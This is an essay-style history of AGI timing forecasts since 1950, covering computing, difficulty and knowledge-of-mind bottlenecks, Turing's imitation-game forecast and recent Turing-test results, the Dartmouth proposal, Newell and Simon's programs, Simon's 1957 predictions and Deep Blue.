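# Compute, difficulty and knowledge of the mind: how arguments that AGI is near have fared since 1950

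## The three bottlenecks and the form of a timing argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual tasks, including tasks that are new to it. A chess program is not AGI, because it can only play chess. The goal is about as old as the electronic computer, but the name is recent. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a discussion of automated warfare, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived it around 2002, according to *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019), a blog's copy of what is evidently Wikipedia's article on AGI. Earlier writers used the terms "strong AI" or "human-level AI".

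Since 1950, researchers have blamed the absence of AGI on three bottlenecks: too little computing power, problems that were harder than they looked, and too little knowledge of how people think. Anyone who believes that one of these bottlenecks is about to end can use that belief to forecast when AGI will arrive, and many people have done so.

They were forecasting different things, and the same article lists several tests for AGI. Nils Nilsson proposed that a machine should do an economically important job at least as well as people do. Goertzel wanted a robot to enrol at a university and take a degree, and Steve Wozniak wanted a machine to walk into an average American home and work out how to make coffee. A program without a body might earn the degree decades before any robot makes the coffee. Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines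 that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI because it includes cost and physical work. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field on a Temple University website, objects that many people now equate AGI with large language models, the text-trained programs behind ChatGPT, and are unaware of the other meanings.

### The three shortages

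In the strict sense, a bottleneck is a shortage that would prevent AGI even if everything else needed were available. A shortage of computing power is the easiest to picture. A home computer could in principle run a national weather service's model, but it is so slow that tomorrow's forecast would not be ready until next week. The program works, so the remedy is more computing power, which people already make, sell and measure. However, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer.

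The claim about difficulty is that a task demands far more than it appears to. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* gives an everyday example: people find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, while for computers the reverse was long true. People judge a task by how much effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to what a machine will need. *A brief history of AI* (2021) describes the result in the field's early decades, when programs succeeded mainly on toy problems and many real problems turned out to be intractable, meaning that as the problem got larger, the work required outgrew any feasible machine.

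Difficulty differs from the other two bottlenecks because it is not a resource whose supply can be charted. When a hard problem is solved, it is usually because somebody has brought more computing to it or found a better method. So a claim about difficulty is mostly a claim about how much of other things, such as computing, AGI requires. The exception is the claim that no amount of these would be enough. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* offers a proof that producing human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, even with noiseless data and a free choice of method. If that holds for AGI as engineers actually pursue it, no trend in computing can be used to predict a date. But the proof concerns an idealised formal problem, and building AGI may not require solving that problem.

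Ordinary speech shows how little people know about their own thinking. Fluent English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but most cannot state the rule. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) attributes the trouble with expert systems, 1980s programs that applied rules written by human specialists, to the same gap. The specialists relied on common sense without realizing it, so they never wrote it down. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a history by Newquist, which reports that early researchers did ask how a machine could think like a human if nobody knew how humans think, but most considered this a minor problem that would be solved in a few years.

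Researchers disagree about how much we must know about the mind to build AGI. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue that builders need a clear idea of how intelligence works, and that most of what anyone knows about this comes from studying the human mind. They add that a machine need not copy that mind in every respect, and that some features of human thought may be historical accidents of no use to an engineer. Their approach would require much less knowledge than building a working copy of a brain.

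### Where the list comes from

No single author seems to have compiled this list of three. The nearest scholarly statement is in *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* (2018), which says that people had grossly underestimated the difficulty of AGI, and also lists too little memory or processing power and an incomplete understanding of human behaviour and the brain. Several of its phrases appear almost word for word in *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research*, so the two texts probably share an origin and should count as one source. The encyclopedia article credits processing power, complexity and "conceptual limitations" to William Clocksin, writing in 2003. On the third item, Clocksin thought the field had the wrong framework, which is not quite the same as ignorance of the mind. He wanted a framework that started from the dependence of intelligence on social and cultural context.

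Partial versions are older. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began attacking the claims of AI researchers in the early 1960s, named two of the shortages in a sentence that *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reproduces. He said that nobody knows the equations of the brain's physical processes, and that solving them would take prohibitively long even if somebody did. Other lists differ. In a 2007 essay, Goertzel blamed failed promises and a deeper appreciation of the difficulties; in a 2012 essay, he named weak hardware, little funding and the trouble of integrating components. *A brief history of AI* explains the first "AI winter", a period of deep funding cuts, by the attempt to imitate human thinking, complexity that researchers had not recognised, and the limits of early neural networks. Time magazine attributes recent progress to compute, data and algorithms.

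The three bottlenecks are a convenient way to sort complaints, but they leave out money, data and the work of fitting parts together, any of which could delay AGI.

### From a shortage to a date

A timing argument dates AGI by the date at which a bottleneck is expected to end. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- Diagnosis: AGI is absent because X is lacking.
- Date: X will be available by year Y.
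- Nothing else: no other shortage will delay AGI beyond year Y.
- Conclusion: AGI will arrive in about year Y.

Any one of the premises can be false while the other two are true. If only the diagnosis is wrong, the forecast can be too late. For example, a forecaster thinks AGI must wait for a complete map of the brain, which they expect in 2060, but engineers build AGI without it in 2040. If only the date is wrong, computers might really be the obstacle, but progress in chips slows down, so the computers and AGI both arrive ten years late. The forecaster can correct that mistake by re-examining the trend. If only the nothing-else premise is false, X arrives on time but AGI does not, and re-examining the trend doesn't help because the forecaster had already read it correctly.

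This depends on the difference between a necessary condition, without which a thing cannot happen, and a sufficient one, which guarantees that it will. Suppose a hospital wants a computer to tell what is wrong with a newborn from its cry, while the baby is still crying. A nurse on the ward can do this but cannot explain how. Any program for the job would have to take in the sound as it arrives, at say 20,000 readings a second, and the hospital's computer can handle only 1,000. The engineers can therefore know that more speed is necessary without knowing what the program would look like. Five years later the hospital buys a computer that handles a million readings a second, but this is not sufficient, because there is still no program to run on it.

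Estimates of the brain's computing power are a little better grounded than the hospital's figure, because the brain proves that this much computing is enough with the right program, but they do not supply the program. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated the program as a separate step. He argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century by estimating the brain's processing power, asking when hardware would match it, and then asking where the software would come from. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, dealt with that last step much more briefly. Summarising a study by Sandberg and Bostrom on emulating a brain in software, he described the task as feasible in the near future "with computing power as the main constraint", a phrase that contains both the diagnosis and the nothing-else premise.

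Forecasters who rely on computing power reply that the shortages are connected. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In the hospital, a cheap fast machine would let fifty people try fifty programs. Sotala suggested that researchers could run a simulated brain, study it, and extract more efficient algorithms, so computing power would lead to knowledge. If this is right, the nothing-else premise is safer than the hospital's experience suggests, though how much safer is an empirical question.

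It is also the question that matters most for the final probability. Suppose a forecaster accepts the diagnosis and assigns a 90% probability to the computers arriving by year Y and 50% to there being no other shortage by then. If the two are independent, the probability of AGI by year Y is 45%. Years of work on hardware trends might raise the 90% to 99%, but the probability of AGI would still be just under 50%.

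Nobody has a comparable trend for missing ideas. Muehlhauser traced a 1977 article in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. McCarthy estimated five to 500 years. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems, including continual learning and reliability, and likewise calls the time to solve them hard to predict. People who think the shortage is one of knowledge tend to give wide ranges or no date, while arguments based on computing power more easily produce precise dates.

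### Units of computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer (strictly, one on numbers with a movable decimal point). FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed. Earlier writers measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine three orders of magnitude faster than another is a thousand times as fast.

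Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, with computers that execute 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. One MIPS is 10^6 instructions per second, so this speed is 10^8 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS. If one instruction does roughly the work of one arithmetic operation, it is also about 10^14 FLOP/s. That last conversion is loose, but the error it introduces is far smaller than the differences between estimates of the brain's computing speed. A machine running at this speed for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Training compute is also a total, the number of operations used to train a model.

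The doubling time is the time in which a quantity doubles. For steady growth, the wait until a machine is fast enough follows from a short formula:

wait = doubling time × log₂(speed required ÷ speed available)

*2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) cites frequent estimates that supercomputers in 2006 had about 1% of the raw power of a human brain, and predicts that those of 2031 will have the power of 10,000 brains. That is a millionfold rise in 25 years. A million is close to 2^20, so the implied doubling time is 25 ÷ 20 years, or 15 months. Going from 1% of a brain's power to 100% requires about 6.6 doublings, which would take a little over eight years. On these figures, a supercomputer would have matched one brain around 2014.

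If the estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundred times too low, a doubling time of 15 months means the predicted date moves by only another eight years. Exponential growth turns huge errors about the brain into modest errors in the date, which is a large part of the appeal of forecasting from hardware. In Sotala's figures, the speed required for a full emulation ranges from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million, while the year in which a million dollars would buy it ranges only from 2019 to 2044. This depends on the growth continuing. If the doubling time is two years, the same hundredfold error moves the date by 13 years.

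### How to grade a forecast

The simplest way to grade a forecast is to check whether the thing it predicted had arrived by the year given. Even this requires knowing what the thing was, and *Artificial Intelligence: A Clarification of Misconceptions, Myths and Desired Status* points out that nobody can systematically evaluate predictions about undefined entities. The fair standard is the forecaster's own definition, read in its original context, because later retellings exaggerate some of the best-known early predictions, as Muehlhauser found when he read the originals. The grade should also depend on how wide the forecast's range is, because a range of five to 500 years can hardly fail and deserves little credit for being right.

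A forecast's reasoning needs a separate grade from its date, because a forecaster can be right about the obstacle and wrong about the date, or the reverse. If computers improved later than the forecaster expected, the missed date is almost no evidence about whether computers were the obstacle. A date that proves right for the wrong reason is no reason to trust the next forecast made the same way.

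The best time to test a timing argument is after the shortage it named has ended. If AGI follows, the whole argument gains support. If AI begins to solve tasks that had been out of reach for decades but AGI does not arrive, the diagnosis was at least partly right, but the premise that nothing else was missing was wrong. If little changes, the shortage was probably not what held the field back. This test works only with the quantity that the forecaster named at the time. Otherwise, a defender can answer every failure by raising the estimate of what the brain does, and the shortage never ends. The higher estimate may be correct, but it belongs to a new forecast, which needs its own date.

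## Turing's forecast of 1950

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest forecasts precise enough to grade. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gave a date, an amount of memory and a test with a numerical threshold. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, so he replaced it with a question about a game.

### The imitation game

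Turing first described the game without a machine. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a computer in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. The game is now better known as the Turing test, and most readers since have taken it to mean that a computer and a person of either sex compete to seem human.

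The interrogator may ask about anything that can be put in typed words. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. In his imagined exchange, the reply to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low. An interrogator could identify a machine that added instantly and perfectly, so Turing expected its programmers to build in mistakes.

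Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game well. By "well" he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The machine therefore needed to win at least 30% of its games. A perfect imitation would win 50%, because the interrogator could only guess.

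Turing gave the 30% as a forecast of how far machines would get by about 2000, and never called it a pass mark. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a tougher version with no questions barred. In the 1950 paper, he also forecast that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

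### Memory, speed and the program

A binary digit, or bit, is a 0 or a 1, and 10^9 of them make 125 megabytes. The computer that Turing used at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, so he was asking for roughly six thousand times as much. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's storage, which in 1950 ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he favoured the low end. He believed that people used only a very small fraction of their storage for the higher types of thinking, though he offered no measurement of that fraction. He thought most of the rest retained what they had seen, which is of little use in a typed conversation. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits, so his machine would have to hold its whole knowledge of the world, and its skill in conversation, in half that space.

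Turing attributed several supposed limits of machines to their small memories. He thought the complaint that machines showed little variety in their behaviour was really about memory, since until recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He expected engineers to fix this without much trouble. He judged that they could already build a memory of 10^7 bits, so capacity had to grow 100-fold in fifty years, which required doubling only once every seven and a half years.

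Turing thought that computers probably did not need to be any faster. The parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he counted this as a margin of safety. But this compares one part with one cell. The brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while a computer of 1950 carried out its instructions more or less one after another, and a factor of a thousand is far too small to make up for that. Turing may later have doubted his view. When the mathematician Max Newman objected in the 1952 broadcast that a complete analysis of chess would take the Manchester machine thousands of millions of years, Turing replied that this time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty". Later forecasters, including Moravec, made operations per second their central quantity.

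In 1950, though, Turing considered the problem to be "mainly one of programming", and he estimated the labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would write

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits,

which is enough to fill the store, provided that nobody takes a day off or throws anything away.

Turing took the fifty years as given and worked out how many people he would need, so the date does not come from this calculation. By the same arithmetic, six hundred people would finish in five years. The calculation also covers only the amount of writing. The sixty programmers would have to know what to write, and Turing himself gave reasons to doubt that they could. He agreed with his critics that nobody can list rules for everything a person should do. One can tell someone to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault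 may light both at once. He also did not expect observers to discover the laws underlying behaviour quickly by watching it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to untried numbers by studying earlier ones. If observers cannot work out a program that small from its answers, watching adults talk is a poor way to find out what to put in a store of 10^9 bits.

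### The child machine

Turing looked for a quicker method by considering how an adult mind develops. He attributed it to the mind's initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Programmers could write just the initial state and teach the machine the rest. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily.

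An experimenter would build one such machine, try to teach it, then change the design and see whether the next machine learned better. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it, whereas mutations are random.

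Turing considered teaching the machine through rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat what it had done shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what had preceded a reward. He thought this method alone would be far too slow, because the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He compared it to making a child discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted another way to communicate with the machine, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders, and he considered building in a complete system of logic. But logic permits a very large number of next steps at every stage, and a brilliant reasoner differs from a "footling" one in which steps they choose. He suggested a couple of rules of thumb for choosing and thought the machine might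 find others for itself.

The child machine greatly reduced what programmers had to know about the mind. They no longer needed a description of adult thought, and Turing expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. They still needed a starting design that could learn, and the plan depended on Turing's guesses that this design would be simple and that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He had taught one machine a few things, but by a method he considered too unorthodox to count as a real success, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

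### What happened

Computer memory reached the size Turing had forecast on time. Around 2000, new home computers often had 64 or 128 megabytes of main memory, and 128 megabytes is slightly more than 10^9 bits. Hard disks of that size had been common for several years.

The program Turing forecast did not arrive. Around 2000, judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's game, had little trouble picking out the machines. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a program named Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing ten of thirty judges in five-minute conversations. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and its ignorance. An IEEE Spectrum article denies that it passed, but also reports that Turing would have let a machine pretend to be a foreigner. The result is weak evidence even by the 30% figure, because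 the program would have fallen short if two fewer judges had been convinced.

Large language models did much better. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public online game in which each interrogator talked to a single partner and then decided whether it was human. With the best instructions tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for people and 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, in which the rates were 54% for GPT-4, 67% for people and 22% for ELIZA. These games were easier for the machine than Turing's, because the interrogator had no real person to compare it with.

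Jones and Bergen next tested Turing's own arrangement in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), having circulated their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was which. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. They told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

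They then repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, 205 Prolific participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
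| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, every language model fooled interrogators well over 30% of the time, the minimum implied by Turing's forecast. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with a persona were right in only 27% of games, below both the 70% maximum he had predicted and the 50% expected by chance. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time. On this evidence, Turing's forecast came true by 2025 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023 if the game with one partner counts. It took about 75 years instead of the 50 he had predicted.

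The 30% figure is easier to reach than it sounds. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 five-minute games against Prolific interrogators, and two more wins would have put it above 30%. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. The 50% standard that Jones and Bergen used is much harder to meet by accident, and ELIZA fell clearly short of it in all three groups.

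### Which parts of the reasoning held up

Turing correctly forecast when 10^9 bits of memory would be available, but he apparently underestimated how much the task needed. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. At 16 bits each, they occupy about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. Engineers can compress them to 4 bits each with some loss of quality, but the total is still about 1,600 times his figure. Both totals lie within the range of estimates for the whole brain that Turing cited, well above the low end, which he preferred. The first method to work therefore used far more than 10^9 bits, but this does not prove that 10^9 are too few, since LLaMa also stores a great deal that five minutes of small talk does not require.

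His view of speed has held up less well. A model of this kind performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces, which comes to roughly 8 × 10^11 operations here. The Manchester computer performed roughly a thousand operations a second, so at that speed one word would take about 26 years.

Turing's idea of teaching the machine, however, was sound. GPT-4.5's developers wrote a comparatively short program that learns, instead of having a team of sixty write out its contents. They trained it on text and corrected its behaviour afterwards, partly with rewards. They cannot fully explain what goes on inside it, as Turing expected of the teacher. But he was wrong about how much education the machine would need, because such models are trained on many thousands of times more words than a child hears. He was right that the obstacle was programming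 and that teaching could overcome it, but teaching needed computing power, which he had said would not be a problem. His 10^9 bits of storage became ordinary around 2000, and they were not enough to make teaching work.

### Passing the test and general intelligence

A machine that wins the imitation game need not be an AGI. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made an extreme version of this objection in 1956, when they argued that a machine could in principle look up every reply in a table of all possible conversations, without doing anything that people would call thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, answers that such a machine is possible only in a world very unlike ours. A rough calculation supports him. Messages in the San Diego experiment could be up to 300 characters long. If there were only two plausible choices for each character, there would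 be 2^300, or about 10^90, possible messages of full length, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The experiment's results raise a more practical objection. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it can write programs and summarise books and ELIZA can do neither. The persona, a few lines about slang and shyness, roughly doubled its score. A test of general ability should not give GPT-4.5 and ELIZA similar scores, or give GPT-4.5 such different scores when its abilities have not changed. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most accurate reasons they gave for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness had not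 known something.

Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the interrogator. Their reply is a fair defence of the result as a measure of imitation, but few interrogators tested the range of abilities that AGI requires.

Turing claimed less than people often say he did. He offered the game as a "criterion" for thinking, and said on the radio in 1952 that he did not want to give a definition. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would lose. Copeland therefore reads success in the game as arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Turing also did not say that winning 30% of five-minute games would amount to thinking. He separately forecast that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without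 expecting to be contradicted. That forecast had failed by 2000, and people still contradict anyone who says that machines think.

For future work, Jones and Bergen suggest conversations of an hour or more, expert interrogators, and payment for correct answers. Such a test would be closer to the one with no questions barred. Turing's estimate for that test was at least a century, which means 2052 at the earliest.

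## Early predictions of general AI within a generation, 1955 to 1970

Turing had predicted that a machine would play the imitation game well within about fifty years. Some of the people who founded AI research over the next few years expected much more, and sooner. They agreed with him that the obstacle was programming, and by 1957 two of them believed they had found a way to overcome it.

### The Dartmouth proposal

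The name "artificial intelligence" caught on through a grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, the designer of IBM's 701 computer. They proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

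The applicants thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer. They did not promise to solve any of them, and they gave no date for a machine as intelligent as a person. But McCarthy privately hoped to have a model of a thinking machine almost ready for programming by the summer of 1956, according to Hertog, who quotes him in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine.

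The applicants conceded in the proposal that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This was a bold claim about Rochester's 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, less than a ten-thousandth of what Turing had asked for.

The summer was a disappointment. The Rockefeller Foundation paid about half of what McCarthy had requested. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, a draft recollection from 1987, McCarthy wrote that almost everyone came for short periods, which did not all overlap, and that there was "no real joint work". In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), he wrote that this was mainly because the participants stuck to their own research agendas. Useful work did follow over the next three years, but it came from people working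 separately. Minsky suggested that a geometry program could save effort by trying to prove only statements that were true in a diagram, and Herbert Gelernter at IBM had such a program working by 1959. McCarthy took an idea about storing symbols in lists from two of the visitors and turned it into the programming language Lisp, which he began in 1958.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth forecast wildly inaccurate but judge that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time. "Wildly inaccurate" fits McCarthy's private hope better than the text of the proposal. Their defence of the applicants, given more fully in an online version, *AI prediction case study 1*, is persuasive. The applicants had built computers and had a record of reducing complicated problems to simple models that worked.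 Computers were already doing mathematics that took a highly skilled person, and nobody had a good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. According to Armstrong and his co-authors, the applicants wrongly assumed that because they could capture part of a familiar concept in a formal model, they could capture the rest.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

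Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the visitors who impressed McCarthy most, stayed only a few days. Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon studied decision-making in organisations at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that finds proofs in symbolic logic.

A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, a previously proved theorem, or a consequence of earlier statements under fixed rules. The Logic Theorist worked mostly backwards. To prove a statement B, it might search for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. If that failed, it tried something else. It chose what to try using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work.

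Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described how their program, the Logic Theorist, performed on a computer that did about 15,000 operations a second. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and asked it to prove the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order. It could use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in less than a minute each.

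They then erased the theorems it had proved and had it try to prove a later one, number 2.12. It failed, though it had earlier found a proof in about ten seconds. When they gave it a single earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes, with a proof of three steps instead of one. People also find a problem easier after solving the ones that lead up to it, and a hint can help them when they are stuck.

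Newell and his colleagues had three reasons for thinking that the Logic Theorist explained human problem solving. It solved the problems, so its processes were sufficient. It responded to hints and to the order of the problems as a person would. And the only other fully specified method was to try every possibility in turn, which they estimated would take hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. They concluded that "nothing more need be added" to make a successful problem solver. They answered the objection that two things can do the same job in different ways by arguing that a theory that works is still better confirmed than theories that nobody has shown to work.

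That answer establishes less than they wanted, because being the only candidate is weak support. They had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data about people, and they admitted that a detailed comparison would have to wait for new experiments. The problems were also tidier than most of what people think about, because they were already written in symbols, with exact rules and an exact test of success. Even within logic, the time the program needed rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in the proof.

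Newell and Simon next tried to separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) introduced what became known as the General Problem Solver. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot yet apply the operation, making the operation possible becomes a new goal. Suppose a letter is on a desk in Leeds and needs to be in Rome. The difference is location, and mailing the letter would reduce it. Mailing requires a stamp, and there isn't one, so the next goal is to get a stamp.

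The same procedure could work on logic and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. But for each new subject, a person had to describe the possible situations, the operations and the kinds of difference that mattered. In many real problems, such as finding out why a company is losing good staff, this is the hard part, because no one has listed the relevant differences in advance.

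### Four predictions for 1967

Simon made the forecast before the General Problem Solver, in a talk on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell published the talk as their joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts.

Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones. Scheduling production in a factory is well-structured. Most executive decisions are ill-structured, because the goal is vague, the important facts are in words, or no practical method of solution exists. Until then, only people had been able to handle such problems. Simon announced that he and Newell now had "the elements of a theory" of how people handle them, and that any large, fast computer could be programmed to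 show intuition, insight and learning.

This is a claim that the third bottleneck, ignorance of how people think, was ending. Since Simon also thought that existing computers were adequate, he saw little left to wait for. He admitted that examples of successful programs were still very few. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned one that learned to tell pictures of two letters apart, one that designed small electric motors, one that played fairly good draughts and one that composed music. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

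1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

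He also said that machines would eventually handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. This is close to AGI, but the only date he gave for it was "in a visible future".

Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, objected in print within months. In *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own lifetime to "never make negative predictions." According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he also thought it irresponsible to write that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell replied that they used the words in exactly the same sense as when applied to people.

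### Chess and Deep Blue

In 1967, the best chess programs could beat casual players but lost to good ones. The prediction came true in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. A chess program on an ordinary laptop now beats any human player, so it no longer matters much that Kasparov's title was not at stake or that six games are a small sample.

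Deep Blue won mainly by searching fast. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 3.6 × 10^10 in three minutes. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead d moves, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 35^d positions. At Deep Blue's speed, three minutes would allow a depth of about 6.8 moves. It looked further ahead by using alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already considered. This never changes the final choice, and at best it doubles the depth, here to 13 or 14 moves. McCarthy recalled that he had thought of the method at Dartmouth in 1956 and recommended it to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM and was not convinced.

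Simon and Newell had expected a different method to succeed. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts the two chess programs that Simon wrote with colleagues, which searched selectively as people do, with programs such as Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, which used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. The reasoning behind the prediction was therefore wrong, as well as the date. The computers of 1957 were far too slow for the method that eventually won, and Simon had not regarded speed as the problem.

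Some evidence supports Simon's view. Deep Blue also relied on rules of thumb for judging positions, which its builders had refined with the help of grandmasters. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. This is closer to the selective search Simon had in mind. But AlphaZero learned which moves to examine by playing millions of games against itself on thousands of specialised chips, and nobody had to understand how grandmasters think.

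In a 1983 account cited by Muehlhauser, Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Deep Blue later played great chess but lacked general intelligence and could not play draughts. McCarthy remarked in 2006 that chess programs do not know that they are chess programs, since the things they represent are mostly positions on a board.

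### Theorems, music and psychology

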